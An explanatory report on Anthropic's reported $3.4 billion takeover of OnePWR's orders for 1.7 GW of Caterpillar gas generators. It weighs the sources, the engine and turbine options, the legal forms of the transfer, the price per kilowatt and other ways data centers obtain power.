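# How Anthropic took over OnePWR's orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators

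## The companies, the machines and why data centers buy their own generators

In late September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, agreed to pay $3.4 billion to take over orders for 1.7 gigawatts (GW) of gas-fired generators. OnePWR Solutions, a power developer in San Antonio, Texas, had placed the orders with the machinery maker Caterpillar about two years earlier. The Financial Times broke the story on 8 November. According to a report on the story published the same day, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), the price includes installation, and the newspaper knew of no larger single purchase of power equipment by an AI company.

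The Financial Times based its report on one person with knowledge of the deal. Both companies declined to comment to the paper, and Reuters could not immediately verify the account, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026). In late September, the investment bank Piper Sandler published a notice that it had advised OnePWR on a $3.4 billion sale to an unnamed "frontier AI lab" (Hong, *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, 2026). The notice is a second source for the seller and the price, but only the Financial Times' source identifies Anthropic as the buyer.

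A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW). For scale, the data centers in Texas, about 413 in all, have an estimated connected load of 7.5 GW, according to COMPASS Research Consortium's *On-Site Power Generation Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers* (2026), a University of Texas white paper. The 1.7 GW is presumably nameplate capacity, the most the generators can produce with all of them running at full power. A data center can count on less than that, because some units will always be under repair or in reserve.

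### The three companies

OnePWR Solutions (2026) described itself in a February press release as a developer of turnkey "behind-the-meter" power. The meter sits where a site's wires join the public grid, and a generator on the customer's side of it can supply the site without drawing on the grid. "Turnkey" means the developer designs the plant, buys the parts and builds it (engineering, procurement and construction, or EPC). OnePWR's customers then paid for electricity under power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy the output of a plant someone else owns.

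OnePWR reported more than 400 MW of equipment in stock in February and expected over 800 MW more within two years. Together that is roughly half a gigawatt less than Anthropic took over in September, and neither company has publicly explained the difference. In March Caterpillar (2026) announced a collaboration with OnePWR and Vero3, a carbon storage firm, on gas plants with carbon capture. The first site was to be 500 MW, and OnePWR would build, own and operate the generators, so six months before the deal it still planned to keep the machines and sell the power.

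Many other companies are in this business. VoltaGrid, one of the better known, agreed in 2025 to supply 2.3 GW of behind-the-meter gas generation for Oracle's part of the Stargate data center project in Texas (S&P Global, 2025). Oilfield service companies have also entered the business, since they already run the same small turbines and engines at wells.

Caterpillar, best known for its yellow construction machines, had sales and revenues of $67.6 billion in 2025. It also makes gas engines under its own name and gas turbines through a subsidiary, Solar Turbines, so the manufacturer's name alone does not identify the kind of machine OnePWR ordered.

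Anthropic needs electricity for computing power, which was its largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Its computing capacity was expected to exceed 3.5 GW in 2026 and grow by as much again in 2027, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Anthropic потратит $3,4 млрд на газовые генераторы для ЦОД мощностью 1,7 ГВт* (2026). The 1.7 GW of generators is a substantial addition but well short of a year's growth.

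### Why not wait for the grid?

Data centers have traditionally bought their electricity from the local utility, and getting connected was cheap. But connecting one to the US grid now takes years, and new generation for the grid can easily take more than five, according to Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the 2 November version of its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic described access to electricity as a limit on data center expansion in several markets, including the United States, EconoTimes reported. Texas, where OnePWR is based, has lighter regulation than most states, but the COMPASS Research Consortium believes that even there big customers are asking for more power than the grid's usual margins can cover.

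A company with its own generators can start sooner, and it has some choice about how to use them later. It can stay off-grid. It can use them as "bridge" power for a few years and keep them as backup once the utility connects the site, as xAI did at its first Memphis data center. Or it can keep the generators as the main supply and use the grid as backup. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects that plan for 99 or 99.9 percent uptime on their own generators, and for a tenth of that downtime once they also have a grid connection. An uptime of 99.9 percent allows about nine hours of outage a year.

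Waiting for power costs a data center more than buying generators. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant for an off-grid data center costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, while a gigawatt used to answer customers' requests can bring in as much as $100 billion a year at gross margins above 90 percent. At that rate the plant pays for itself in about 20 days. The $100 billion is their upper estimate, and Anthropic appears to earn much less per gigawatt. Its second-quarter revenue is equivalent to about $46 billion a year. Spread over the 3.5 GW it expected to have in 2026, that is about $13 billion per gigawatt, or between $6 billion and $7 billion after computing costs. (The true figure is probably higher, since Anthropic presumably had less than 3.5 GW in the spring and used part of it to train new models.) The plant would then take months to pay for itself, but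 a year without power would still cost Anthropic more than the plant.

By September 2026, SemiAnalysis had counted 75 GW of firm orders for equipment to power AI data centers behind the meter, including about 20 GW from the second quarter. But it expected only about 3 GW of US computing capacity to be running on such power by the end of the year. Anthropic had already signed a deal for 300 to 500 MW with Enchanted Rock, a supplier of small gas engines, and its main Texas campus will have over 1.5 GW of off-grid generation. No source connects the OnePWR generators to that campus, and it is not known where Anthropic will use them.

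### Anthropic Direct

The purchase also fits a change in how Anthropic gets its computing power. It has mostly rented from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both invest in it and compete with it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), made public on 26 October, warned that these suppliers could put their own needs first and could learn about its plans from its orders, as Forlini reported. In response, Anthropic has a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and places them in dedicated data centers that partners run on its behalf.

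This lets Anthropic commit to a data center and its chips separately. The data center takes longer to obtain but costs much less, so Anthropic can commit to it early and put off the chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to the S-1 as quoted by Hong. Anthropic then has a building ready if demand exceeds forecasts, as it admits has happened before, and has committed only the smaller sum if demand falls short. The first data center under this arrangement opened in 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

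Generators belong on the building's side of that split. Anthropic listed them, along with turbines and transformers, among the equipment that can take years to procure. They cost little next to the chips, and they will power whichever chips eventually arrive. This classification is an inference, because Anthropic did not mention OnePWR in the amended S-1 or disclose whether the roughly $895 billion of commitments reported there includes the generators.

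Anthropic's purchase of the generators is unusual because under Anthropic Direct its partners normally find the land and the power. In August 2026, for instance, Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a platform that will develop data centers and lease them to Anthropic. Funds managed by Macquarie and the Singaporean investor GIC will own the platform. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, according to Global Data Center Hub's reading of the S-1, and the OnePWR deal is seven times that. Anthropic had first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, and took over the generator orders when OnePWR needed money to complete them. This suggests that Anthropic wanted the power and accepted owning the generators in order to get it. It may still hand them to a partner to install and run.

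### Gas engines and gas turbines

A gas engine works like a truck engine, scaled up. Gas and air burn in cylinders, the pistons turn a crankshaft, and the crankshaft turns a generator. In a gas turbine, a compressor squeezes air into a chamber where gas burns continuously, and the hot exhaust spins a bladed shaft instead of pushing pistons. Jet engines work on the same principle, and some of the turbines that data centers buy are adapted jet engines.

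The figures below are typical values, and individual models vary.

| | Gas engine | Gas turbine |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one unit | 0.5 to 20 MW | A few MW to several hundred MW |
| Share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity | About 40 to 48% | About 30 to 40% alone; around 60% in large plants that also use the exhaust heat to make steam |
| Time from start to full output | Under a minute to about 10 minutes | About 10 minutes for small units; an hour or more for large plants with steam |
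| Use at data centers | Main supply, bridge power, sometimes backup | Mostly main supply and bridge power |
| Units needed for 1.7 GW | About 680 at 2.5 MW | About 45 at 38 MW |

At the sizes a single data center would use, engines generally get more electricity out of the same gas than turbines do. They also cope better with a load that rises and falls, because the operator can switch off some engines and keep the rest near full power, where they are most efficient. A turbine running at half power wastes more fuel. An engine plant also needs smaller reserves, because losing one 2.5 MW engine out of 680 removes 0.15 percent of the supply, while losing one of 45 turbines removes more than 2 percent. However, a turbine plant has far fewer machines to install and connect, takes up less floor space for the same power, and runs longer between services.

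Either kind can serve as the main supply. For backup, data centers have usually bought diesel engines, because they can run on fuel stored on site if the gas pipeline fails. The Financial Times described the OnePWR machines as power for Anthropic's data centers, and a purchase of this size would be very expensive if it were only for backup.

The unit counts in the table are illustrative. A 2.5 MW machine is a common size in Caterpillar's engine range, and 38 MW is about the largest turbine that Solar Turbines makes. Actual projects fall on both sides of these numbers:

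- OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, uses more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW, according to Holbrook and colleagues. At that size 1.7 GW would take 400 engines.
- Titus Low Carbon Ventures, another Texas developer, is contracting for up to 202 engines with a total of 673 MW, as described in EnergyTech's *Texas Projects Combine Natural Gas, Renewables, and AI for Next-Gen Data Centers*. That works out at about 3.3 MW each, or some 510 engines for 1.7 GW.
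- Frontier Infrastructure ordered 16 turbines from Baker Hughes for up to 270 MW, Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reported. About 100 of those would make 1.7 GW.
- xAI has a permit in Mississippi for 41 turbines that total 1.2 GW, so it would need 58 of the same average size.

The engines at the OpenAI campus have a combined nameplate capacity of at least 2.1 GW, for 1.4 GW of computing equipment. The surplus has to power cooling and make up for engines that are out of service. With the same margin, Anthropic's 1.7 GW would support about 1.1 GW of computing equipment, although a site with a grid connection could need less reserve capacity.

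### Which machines did OnePWR order?

No public source names the model or reliably states whether the machines are engines or turbines. The claim that they are turbines comes from the headline of a Tom's Hardware article, *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. The article itself credits Reuters and describes the purchase only as "gas-fired generators". *Anthropic buys US$3.4B in generators for AI data centers* (Chang, 2026) refers to "heavy-duty gas-fired generators", and Hong used nearly the same phrase.

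The reporters presumably used "heavy-duty" to mean only that the generators are big and built for continuous work. The term is a little misleading because in the power industry, a heavy-duty gas turbine is a very large machine for a utility's power station, often with a capacity of several hundred megawatts. Caterpillar does not make those turbines.

The companies' announcements give little detail about the machines. In February, OnePWR referred to "power generation equipment", and in March, Caterpillar offered the joint project its whole range, including gas engines and turbines.

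Caterpillar's other data center orders are better evidence, and they make engines the likelier guess for OnePWR's orders. An Austin power supplier is spending $840 million on large Caterpillar gas engines, including the CG260-16 and G3520, for behind-the-meter and bridge power, Manufacturing Dive reported. The first 2 GW of the Monarch campus in West Virginia will run on Caterpillar's G3516 engines with batteries alongside, according to Construction Owners' *Caterpillar Powers Monarch AI Campus in West Virginia*. But Solar Turbines also sells to this market, and an order of 1.7 GW is large enough to include both engines and turbines.

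## How the orders passed from OnePWR to Anthropic

OnePWR ordered the generators around the autumn of 2024. For an order of this kind, the buyer usually pays a deposit to secure a place in the manufacturer's production schedule, further installments while the factory builds the machines, and the rest around delivery. OnePWR's terms are not public. ServerNews reported that OnePWR ordered before the recent price rises, so if the contract fixed the prices, the orders gained value while OnePWR held them.

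By February 2026 part of OnePWR's equipment had arrived. OnePWR Solutions reported 400 MW in stock, along with the "balance of plant", everything a power plant needs besides the generators, such as transformers, switchgear and pipework. The press release's headline described 1.2 GW of assets as "ready for deployment", but 800 MW of that had yet to arrive and was due within 24 months. OnePWR hoped to have several plants running in 2026 and 2027. It also invited inquiries about its current stock, so some of the machines presumably had no customer yet.

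OnePWR needed outside money to complete the purchase, as Stan relayed from the Financial Times. The sum is not public, but OnePWR's business model helps explain the need. A developer that sells electricity under a power purchase agreement pays for the plant upfront and earns the money back over many years, so it normally borrows most of the cost. Lenders want a signed agreement with a customer who can pay for the whole term, but OnePWR seems to have ordered the generators before looking for customers. With over 800 MW due within two years, it would have had to pay Caterpillar well before it earned income from selling electricity.

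Anthropic started out as a customer for the electricity. Under that plan OnePWR would have kept the generators, and its contract with Anthropic might have persuaded a lender to finance it. Neither company has explained why they dropped the plan. One likely reason is the risk to Anthropic. If OnePWR had missed a payment, Caterpillar might have given the slots to someone else, leaving Anthropic with a contract for electricity from a plant without generators. Anthropic could also raise money far more easily than a small developer, since it was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $1.3 trillion.

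The two companies signed in late September. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Caterpillar did not have to fit another large order into its schedule, because Anthropic took over existing ones. Hong wrote that the generators should become available over the next two years. A Chinese report on the Financial Times story, 凤凰网's *AI缺电有多严重？* (2026), says Anthropic will receive them in stages, starting in the near term. An early start would make sense if the deal includes the machines OnePWR already had in stock.

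The takeover also affects OnePWR's carbon capture project, which Caterpillar expected to launch in 2026. If Anthropic has taken all of OnePWR's generators, the project's first site will need other generators, unless Anthropic will be the site's customer.

### What changed hands

| Item | Did it pass to Anthropic? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with Caterpillar for 1.7 GW | Yes | Financial Times, as relayed by Stan and others |
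| Engineering and construction for the installation | Yes, in some form | Financial Times; the relays differ in wording |
| OnePWR itself | No | Financial Times, as relayed by Stan, EconoTimes and 凤凰网 |
| OnePWR's staff | No | Financial Times, as relayed by Stan and 凤凰网 |
| The 400 MW or more in stock in February | Unclear | The reports mention only orders |
| Balance of plant in stock | Unclear | The reports do not mention it |

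The second and fourth rows are hard to reconcile. The ability to build a power plant depends mostly on people who know how to do it, and it is unclear how Anthropic acquired that ability without hiring any of them.

The answer may lie in the reports' wording. Hong wrote that the deal included engineering and construction "capabilities", and 凤凰网 used the Chinese equivalent. Chang and EconoTimes wrote "services", which a company can buy without hiring anyone, while Stan and Tom's Hardware mentioned only the work needed to install the machines. ServerNews reports that OnePWR will help install the equipment at Anthropic's data centers, including engineering and construction. If so, OnePWR's engineers stayed with the company because it still had the work to do, now as Anthropic's contractor.

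This is the most likely explanation, although ServerNews relied on reports from the Financial Times and the trade site Datacenter Dynamics. Alternatively, OnePWR may have hired outside firms for much of the design and construction, then passed those contracts to Anthropic along with the drawings. In February, OnePWR advertised an "integrated" EPC team, but a developer can use that word for a group of subcontractors.

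If OnePWR does the work, Anthropic depends on a company that recently ran short of money to keep its engineers and finish the job. If outside firms do it, Anthropic could carry on without OnePWR. David Coker, OnePWR's chief executive, said in the February release that "access to equipment alone doesn't solve today's power constraints". He was promoting OnePWR's services, but the same would be true for Anthropic if the construction side of the deal goes wrong.

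Anthropic seems to have wanted only the generators and their installation. A buyer that also wants the developer's staff can buy the developer, as Nscale did in March 2026 when it combined with AIPCorp, the developer of the Monarch campus in West Virginia. Nscale is an AI cloud company from which Anthropic has agreed to rent $44.6 billion of computing capacity. AIPCorp had ordered Caterpillar engines for the campus's first phase, with deliveries from September 2026 to August 2027, according to *RunReady* (2026), the magazine of the Caterpillar dealer Cleveland Brothers. Daniel Shapiro was AIPCorp's chief executive when it placed the order, and Nscale gave his title as Chief Power Officer when it announced the combination. Nscale thus gained the orders, the site and Shapiro, who had arranged both.

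### Piper Sandler's description of the deal

According to Hong, Piper Sandler's notice described the transaction as the sale of OnePWR's power generation platform. Bankers generally use "platform" for a working business, with managers, contracts and projects, so someone who had read only the notice would have concluded that OnePWR had sold most of its business. But the Financial Times reported that Anthropic took over a set of orders, not the company or its staff.

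The bank's other notices make the conflict look smaller. Piper Sandler's list of its recent deals, *Investment Banking Transactions*, has twelve mergers and acquisitions dated between mid-June and the start of August 2026. One of them is an "assumption reinsurance agreement" between Guaranty Association Benefits Company and the insurer Pacific Life. Such an agreement transfers policies, and the responsibility to policyholders, from one insurer to another, and neither has to change owners. The bank filed it under mergers and acquisitions as a "sell-side" deal, so it could easily have treated a transfer of generator orders as a sale too.

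All twelve entries also name the other party, but the OnePWR notice did not, which suggests that Anthropic had asked not to be named.

Both accounts put the price at $3.4 billion, but OnePWR may have received much less. If Anthropic took over orders that OnePWR had only partly paid for, most of the money could go to Caterpillar as the machines arrive, and some to whoever installs them. OnePWR would get back its deposits and perhaps a profit. The $3.4 billion may include the obligations Anthropic took on, since banks often count these in the size of a deal, and a larger figure is better advertising. No public source shows how the money is divided.

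The date of the notice is also uncertain. Hong placed it in late September, as the Financial Times did the deal itself, but the address of the bank's web page ends in 20260901, which looks like 1 September. The bank may have posted the notice some weeks after the date it gave the deal. A copy of Piper Sandler's list from 18 September has no OnePWR entry and nothing dated later than 1 August. The bank had listed 20 deals for the six weeks before 1 August, so it had probably fallen behind. The first of the month could also be a placeholder for "September", as the entry for 1 August falls on a Saturday, an odd day to announce a merger. Or OnePWR and Anthropic may have agreed the main terms at the start of September and signed the final contract near the end.

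On any of these readings, the notice appeared more than five weeks before the Financial Times story of 8 November, so the bank cannot have taken its figure from the newspaper. This makes the notice the best independent evidence that the deal took place.

### How a company takes over another's order

The legal form of the takeover is not public. US law allows several forms, which differ in whether the manufacturer has a say and who must pay if something goes wrong.

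OnePWR had a contractual right to receive generators and a duty to pay for them. It could transfer the right to Anthropic (assignment) and arrange for Anthropic to perform the duty (delegation). In a novation, the manufacturer, the old buyer and the new buyer agree to replace the contract with one in which the new buyer takes the old buyer's place. If a subsidiary holds the contract, the new buyer can buy the subsidiary and leave the contract as it is.

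Suppose the buyer of a $100 million order has paid $20 million so far:

| Form | Must the manufacturer consent? | Who owes the other $80 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment of rights alone | Not unless the contract requires it or the change would seriously burden the manufacturer | The original buyer |
| Assignment with delegation | Often not by default, but many contracts require it | The new buyer, and the original buyer if the new one fails to pay |
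| Novation | Always | The new buyer alone |
| Purchase of a subsidiary | Not unless the contract restricts a change of ownership | The subsidiary, as before |

The default rules for assignment and delegation come from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on the sale of goods that nearly every US state has adopted. A contract can override most of them. The maker of an expensive machine with a long waiting list has good reason to restrict transfers, since it will want to know who will pay and may not want customers to trade their places in the queue. If the contract doesn't restrict transfers and the original buyer delegates its duties, the manufacturer can still demand assurances that the new buyer will perform, and it keeps its claim against the original buyer.

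Assignment of rights alone does not fit this deal, because it would have left OnePWR owing money it did not have. Assignment with delegation is possible, but OnePWR would have remained liable for the unpaid part of a very large order, and Caterpillar could have pursued OnePWR for the money if Anthropic had stopped paying.

Novation is closer to the Financial Times account, in which Anthropic "took over" the orders. A developer that had struggled to finance them would also have wanted a complete release. Caterpillar would have had to agree, and it had reasons to, since it would replace a customer that was short of money with one that had far more, and it already worked with OnePWR on the carbon capture project. But if OnePWR had defaulted, Caterpillar could probably have sold the same machines to someone else at a higher price, so it may have asked for something in return for its consent,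 such as a higher price on the later deliveries.

The purchase of a subsidiary would also fit, and would make both descriptions of the deal literally true. Developers often set up a separate company to hold a project's contracts and equipment, with no employees. If OnePWR had put the orders into such a company and sold it, Piper Sandler could call this the sale of a platform, and the Financial Times could correctly report that Anthropic had bought neither OnePWR nor its workforce.

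A recent deal in the same industry took this form. Polaris Technology, a data center developer advised by the law firm Milbank (2026), sold its subsidiary Polaris DS to the data center company Core Scientific for about $444 million in cash. Polaris DS had agreements with an Oklahoma utility for 440 MW of grid power. Core Scientific wanted that power to expand its Muskogee campus, and it obtained the agreements by buying the company that had signed them.

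The parties could also have combined several forms. The machines in OnePWR's stock were already built, so if the deal included them, OnePWR could have sold them to Anthropic like any other goods. It could have transferred the undelivered orders by novation and signed a separate contract for the construction work. Any lender with a claim on the stock or the orders would have had to release that claim first. Consent to transfer the orders might have had to come from a dealer instead of Caterpillar, because Caterpillar sells through a large network of independent dealers and OnePWR may have contracted with one of them.

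### From 1.2 GW to 1.7 GW

The equipment totals also differ. OnePWR counted a little over 1.2 GW in February but passed on orders for 1.7 GW seven months later.

The dates explain some of the difference. OnePWR's February count included deliveries up to early 2028, while Anthropic expects machines until about the autumn of that year. OnePWR was expecting over 800 MW in 24 months, or about 33 MW a month. At that rate, another seven to nine months would add 230 to 300 MW, roughly half of the gap. OnePWR also wrote "more than" before both of its figures, so the true total could have been somewhat higher.

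New orders could account for the rest. A month after the February count, OnePWR and Caterpillar announced the carbon capture project's first site, which was to have 500 MW, almost exactly the difference. But the match may well be a coincidence. The Financial Times reported that the orders were about two years old, and a company that needed help to pay for its existing orders was in a poor position to add 500 MW.

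The real gap could also be wider. OnePWR did not name the manufacturer of its equipment in February, so part of the 1.2 GW may have come from other companies. OnePWR may also have sold or installed some of its stock before September. And if Anthropic took over only the machines that Caterpillar had yet to deliver, as the word "orders" implies, the February figure to compare with is 800 MW, which leaves 900 MW to explain.

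The 1.7 GW figure may be correct, but it is the least well supported of the main figures. It comes only from the Financial Times' single source, while the price also appears in Piper Sandler's notice. Any figure calculated from both, such as the price per kilowatt, therefore depends on the accuracy of that source's information.

### How reliable is the account?

The many reports of the deal add little independent support for it. Tom's Hardware relied on Reuters, which had relayed the Financial Times. ServerNews used the Financial Times and Datacenter Dynamics, and 凤凰网 used the Financial Times. Stan stated that The Next Web had not confirmed the deal. Bloomberg and Fortune asked Anthropic and OnePWR for comment and got no immediate reply. Differences between these reports, such as those on the construction work, are more likely to come from paraphrase than from new information.

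The two companies' silence is weak evidence either way. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and US securities law discourages companies at that stage from making statements outside their prospectus. OnePWR had probably signed a confidentiality agreement, since even its bank did not name the buyer.

Other evidence supports parts of the story. OnePWR's press release shows that it had a large amount of generating equipment on order, and Caterpillar's shows that the two companies worked together. Piper Sandler's notice confirms that OnePWR made a $3.4 billion sale to an AI lab, and only a handful of labs could afford that price. Only the Financial Times reports that the buyer was Anthropic, that OnePWR was short of money, that Anthropic had first meant to buy electricity, and that no staff moved. The newspaper's account matches the notice on the seller, the price and the kind of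 buyer, so its source very probably knew about the deal. This is a good reason to believe that Anthropic was the buyer, but a weaker reason to trust each detail, because a person can know who bought something without knowing exactly how the contract divides up the work.

The 2 November version of Anthropic's share prospectus, which should in principle settle the matter, does not name OnePWR. On 10 November, Hong cited an amended version in which Anthropic's total commitments were higher. The table shows how the figures changed.

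| Commitments | 2 November version (EconoTimes) | Version cited on 10 November (Hong) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $895.4 billion | $900.9 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Due by 2030 | $447.5 billion | $451.6 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Due within 12 months of 30 September | $69.8 billion | $70.7 billion | $0.9 billion |

The increase probably does not come from the generators. Anthropic signed the deal in late September, so if it counts the generators among its commitments at all, they should already have been in the earlier total. The increase also includes $1.4 billion due after 2030, which can hardly be for these machines, since all of them should arrive before 2030. The $4.1 billion is enough to cover a $3.4 billion purchase with payments spread over two years, but Anthropic was signing other contracts during the same weeks, and $3.4 billion is less than 0.4 percent of the total,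 too little to identify.

The amended prospectus discusses gas power as a risk. Anthropic wrote that data center operators "increasingly rely on natural gas-fired generation" and that it expects more competition for gas and pipeline capacity. The passage Hong quoted does not mention generators of Anthropic's own. That would make sense if Anthropic plans to hand the machines to a partner, but it may also have written the passage before the deal and left it unchanged.

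Anthropic may eventually have to publish the contract. US securities rules generally require a company to file a contract for property or equipment that costs more than 15 percent of its existing fixed assets, even if such purchases are part of its ordinary business. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, so $3.4 billion could well exceed that threshold. Immaterial contracts are exempt, though, and a company with $900 billion of commitments could argue that this one is immaterial. The annual report for 2026, due in early 2027, might be more informative even without the contract. It should show how much Anthropic had spent on equipment by the end of the year, and a large deposit or a first batch of generators would stand out against the $482 million spent in the first half.

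## What Anthropic paid, compared with other ways of getting power

Anthropic paid $3.4 billion for 1.7 million kilowatts (kW) of generators, or about $2,000 per kW. Both figures are rounded, so the exact price could be between about $1,910 and $2,090 per kW. This price is for nameplate capacity. The OpenAI campus in Texas has about 1.5 kW of engines for every kW of computing equipment. With the same margin, Anthropic's generators would cost about $3,000 for each kW of computing they support.

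The price reportedly includes installation, but no source gives separate figures for the generators and the installation. The price OnePWR originally got from Caterpillar and the profit OnePWR made are also unknown. Each $100 per kilowatt that OnePWR charged above its own costs would have earned it $170 million, so even a small markup would have been a lot of money for a company of its size.

The largest uncertainty is whether the $3.4 billion includes what OnePWR still owed Caterpillar. If it doesn't, the generators cost Anthropic more than $2,000 per kilowatt. For example, if OnePWR had ordered them at $1,000 per kilowatt and paid 30 percent, Anthropic would still owe Caterpillar $700 per kilowatt, for a total of $2,700 per kilowatt. But OnePWR would then have received $2,000 per kilowatt for orders on which it had spent $300, a profit of almost $2.9 billion. A company with orders that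 valuable could probably have found a lender. Stan also relayed the $3.4 billion as the price of the generators, not of the right to buy them. So $2,000 per kilowatt is probably close to the full price.

### Prices of other gas plants

| Purchase or estimate | Capacity | Price | Per kW | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OnePWR's orders | 1,700 MW | $3.4 billion | $2,000 | New generators and, reportedly, installation |
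| El Paso Electric, plant by ERock | 366 MW | $473 million | $1,290 | A new plant; no breakdown is public |
| CPS Energy, existing Texas plants | 1,632 MW | $1.387 billion | $850 | Finished plants with sites and grid connections |
| Elon Musk, APR Energy | Over 1,000 MW | About $1 billion (estimate) | Under $1,000 | A company and its fleet of mobile turbines |
| NextEra Energy's estimate, 2025 | – | – | $2,400 | A complete new plant that also uses exhaust heat |
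| SemiAnalysis estimate, 2026 | 1,000 MW of computing | $5 billion | $3,300 | A complete off-grid plant |

The closest comparison is the El Paso plant. EnergyCapital HTX reported that ERock, the Houston company formerly called Enchanted Rock, has started building it to supply a Meta data center. Like the OnePWR deal, it involves new gas-fired equipment in Texas for an AI company's data center, but it costs $710 less per kilowatt. However, El Paso Electric is a utility, and ERock's chief executive, John Carrington, described the plant as a flexible asset for the grid. A plant backed by a grid needs fewer spare engines and may run for fewer hours, so it can use cheaper engines. The $473 million may also leave out work that the utility does itself.

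CPS Energy, San Antonio's city-owned utility, bought working power plants for less than half as much per kilowatt as Anthropic paid. But it bought them in 2025, and they are peaking plants, which run mainly when demand is high. Their value depends on electricity prices in the Texas market. Their locations are also fixed, so a company that wants to power a data center elsewhere gains little from owning them. Anthropic can put its generators wherever it has land, gas and a permit.

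APR Energy's gas and diesel turbines are mounted on trailers, so they can be moved too. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk spent estimated $1 billion on an energy company*, reports that Musk bought the company to power xAI and that the purchase became public only through a Federal Trade Commission document. The $1 billion price is an estimate, and a used fleet should cost less than new machines. Small mobile turbines also tend to burn more gas than large engines for the same electricity, which matters more the longer they run.

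Estimates for completely new plants are higher than the price Anthropic paid. In 2025 John Ketchum, the chief executive of the power company NextEra Energy, put the cost of a new gas plant at about $2,400 per kilowatt, roughly three times what his company had paid in 2022. His estimate was for a combined-cycle plant, which makes steam from the exhaust heat. Such a plant costs more and takes longer to build than a set of engines, but needs less gas.

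SemiAnalysis's estimate of $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment is about $3,300 per kilowatt of generators if the plant has the same margin as the OpenAI campus. Anthropic paid the equivalent of $3 billion per gigawatt of computing. It could have paid less partly because OnePWR got a good price by ordering in 2024, and partly because Anthropic still has to buy other things, such as batteries, a gas connection or some of the electrical equipment. If those remaining purchases explain the whole difference, Anthropic must spend more than $2 billion on them before the generators can run a data center off-grid.

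A price of $2,000 is high for gas equipment in general but ordinary for new equipment in 2026, and it could be low if it covers a finished plant.

### Other ways to get the power

Anthropic could have placed a new order instead, and it had just done so with another supplier. ERock announced in its second-quarter results, published in August, that it would provide Anthropic with 470 MW of equipment. This is presumably the deal that SemiAnalysis had put at 300 to 500 MW. EnergyCapital HTX doesn't report a price for the deal. With a new order, Anthropic can choose the model, deal directly with the manufacturer and avoid paying a middleman.

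ERock might deliver before OnePWR's last machines arrive. ERock expects to turn most of its backlog, about $1.7 billion of orders, into revenue by the end of 2027, while the OnePWR generators should become available over two years from September 2026. But ERock could not easily have supplied another 1.7 GW. By the end of 2026, it expects its factories to be able to assemble about 1.2 GW, presumably per year. Anthropic's order would have used all of that capacity for 17 months, and ERock would have had to supply its existing customers first. Larger manufacturers have more capacity but also long queues.

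A company can also let a supplier handle the generators and buy the electricity under a long-term contract, as Microsoft has done with the power supplier Joulent. Anthropic originally planned to do this with OnePWR. The customer avoids a large upfront payment but depends on the supplier to finance and finish the project, which OnePWR had trouble doing.

The customer may still bear the other risks. In Anthropic's S-1, Global Data Center Hub found power and data center arrangements with initial terms of 20 years and prices that rise every year. Some also pass on fuel costs without a cap, so Anthropic would pay more if gas prices rose, as it would if it owned the generators. Its leases of equipment from the chip company Broadcom run for only five years. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of another company's power purchase contract, for a data center operator in the United States.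 If Anthropic stops needing the power, it can sell generators it owns, but it may have to keep paying under a 20-year contract.

Owning may also be cheaper, because Anthropic can probably borrow at lower rates than a developer. For example, if the generators last 20 years and average two thirds of their maximum output, a price of $2,000 per kilowatt works out to about $204 per kilowatt a year at 8 percent interest, or 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour before fuel and maintenance. At 12 percent, which a small developer might pay, it is $268 a year, or 4.6 cents. Over 1.7 GW the difference is about $109 million a year, and the developer would also want a profit.

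Google's parent company, Alphabet, went further and agreed in December 2025 to buy a developer, Intersect, which builds power plants and data centers next to each other. Alphabet agreed to pay $4.75 billion in cash and take on debt. Intersect expected to have 10.8 GW of power running or in development by 2028. The cash price works out to $440 per kilowatt of that capacity, but the figure means little because most of the projects still needed money to build and the sale left out some of the existing plants. Google mainly gained people who knew how to find sites and get projects approved, along with the projects they had started. Anthropic got no staff from OnePWR and, as far as is known, no sites.

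Musk also took over a company when he bought APR Energy, but he seems to have wanted it for its turbines. They were already built, so he did not have to wait for a factory to make them.

The fastest option is to rent computers that already have power. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The capacity began to arrive that month. But SpaceX develops competing models, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic cannot count on having the capacity next year.

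| Route | Example | Speed | Control | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over an order | Anthropic and OnePWR | Deliveries over about two years | Full, but the model is already chosen | The site is not ready when the machines arrive |
| Place a new order | Anthropic and ERock | Depends on the manufacturer's queue | Full | Late delivery |
| Sign an electricity contract | Microsoft and Joulent | Depends on the supplier's equipment and financing | Only what the contract gives | The supplier fails, or the customer pays for power it no longer needs |
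| Buy a developer | Google and Intersect | Fast for projects already under way | Full, with staff and sites | Some projects never get built |
| Rent computers with power | Anthropic and SpaceX | Weeks | Little | High rent and short notice |

Large AI companies combine these ways of getting power. Anthropic has used at least four of them, and the OnePWR purchase does not tie it to one supplier or one site.

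### When does taking over an order pay?
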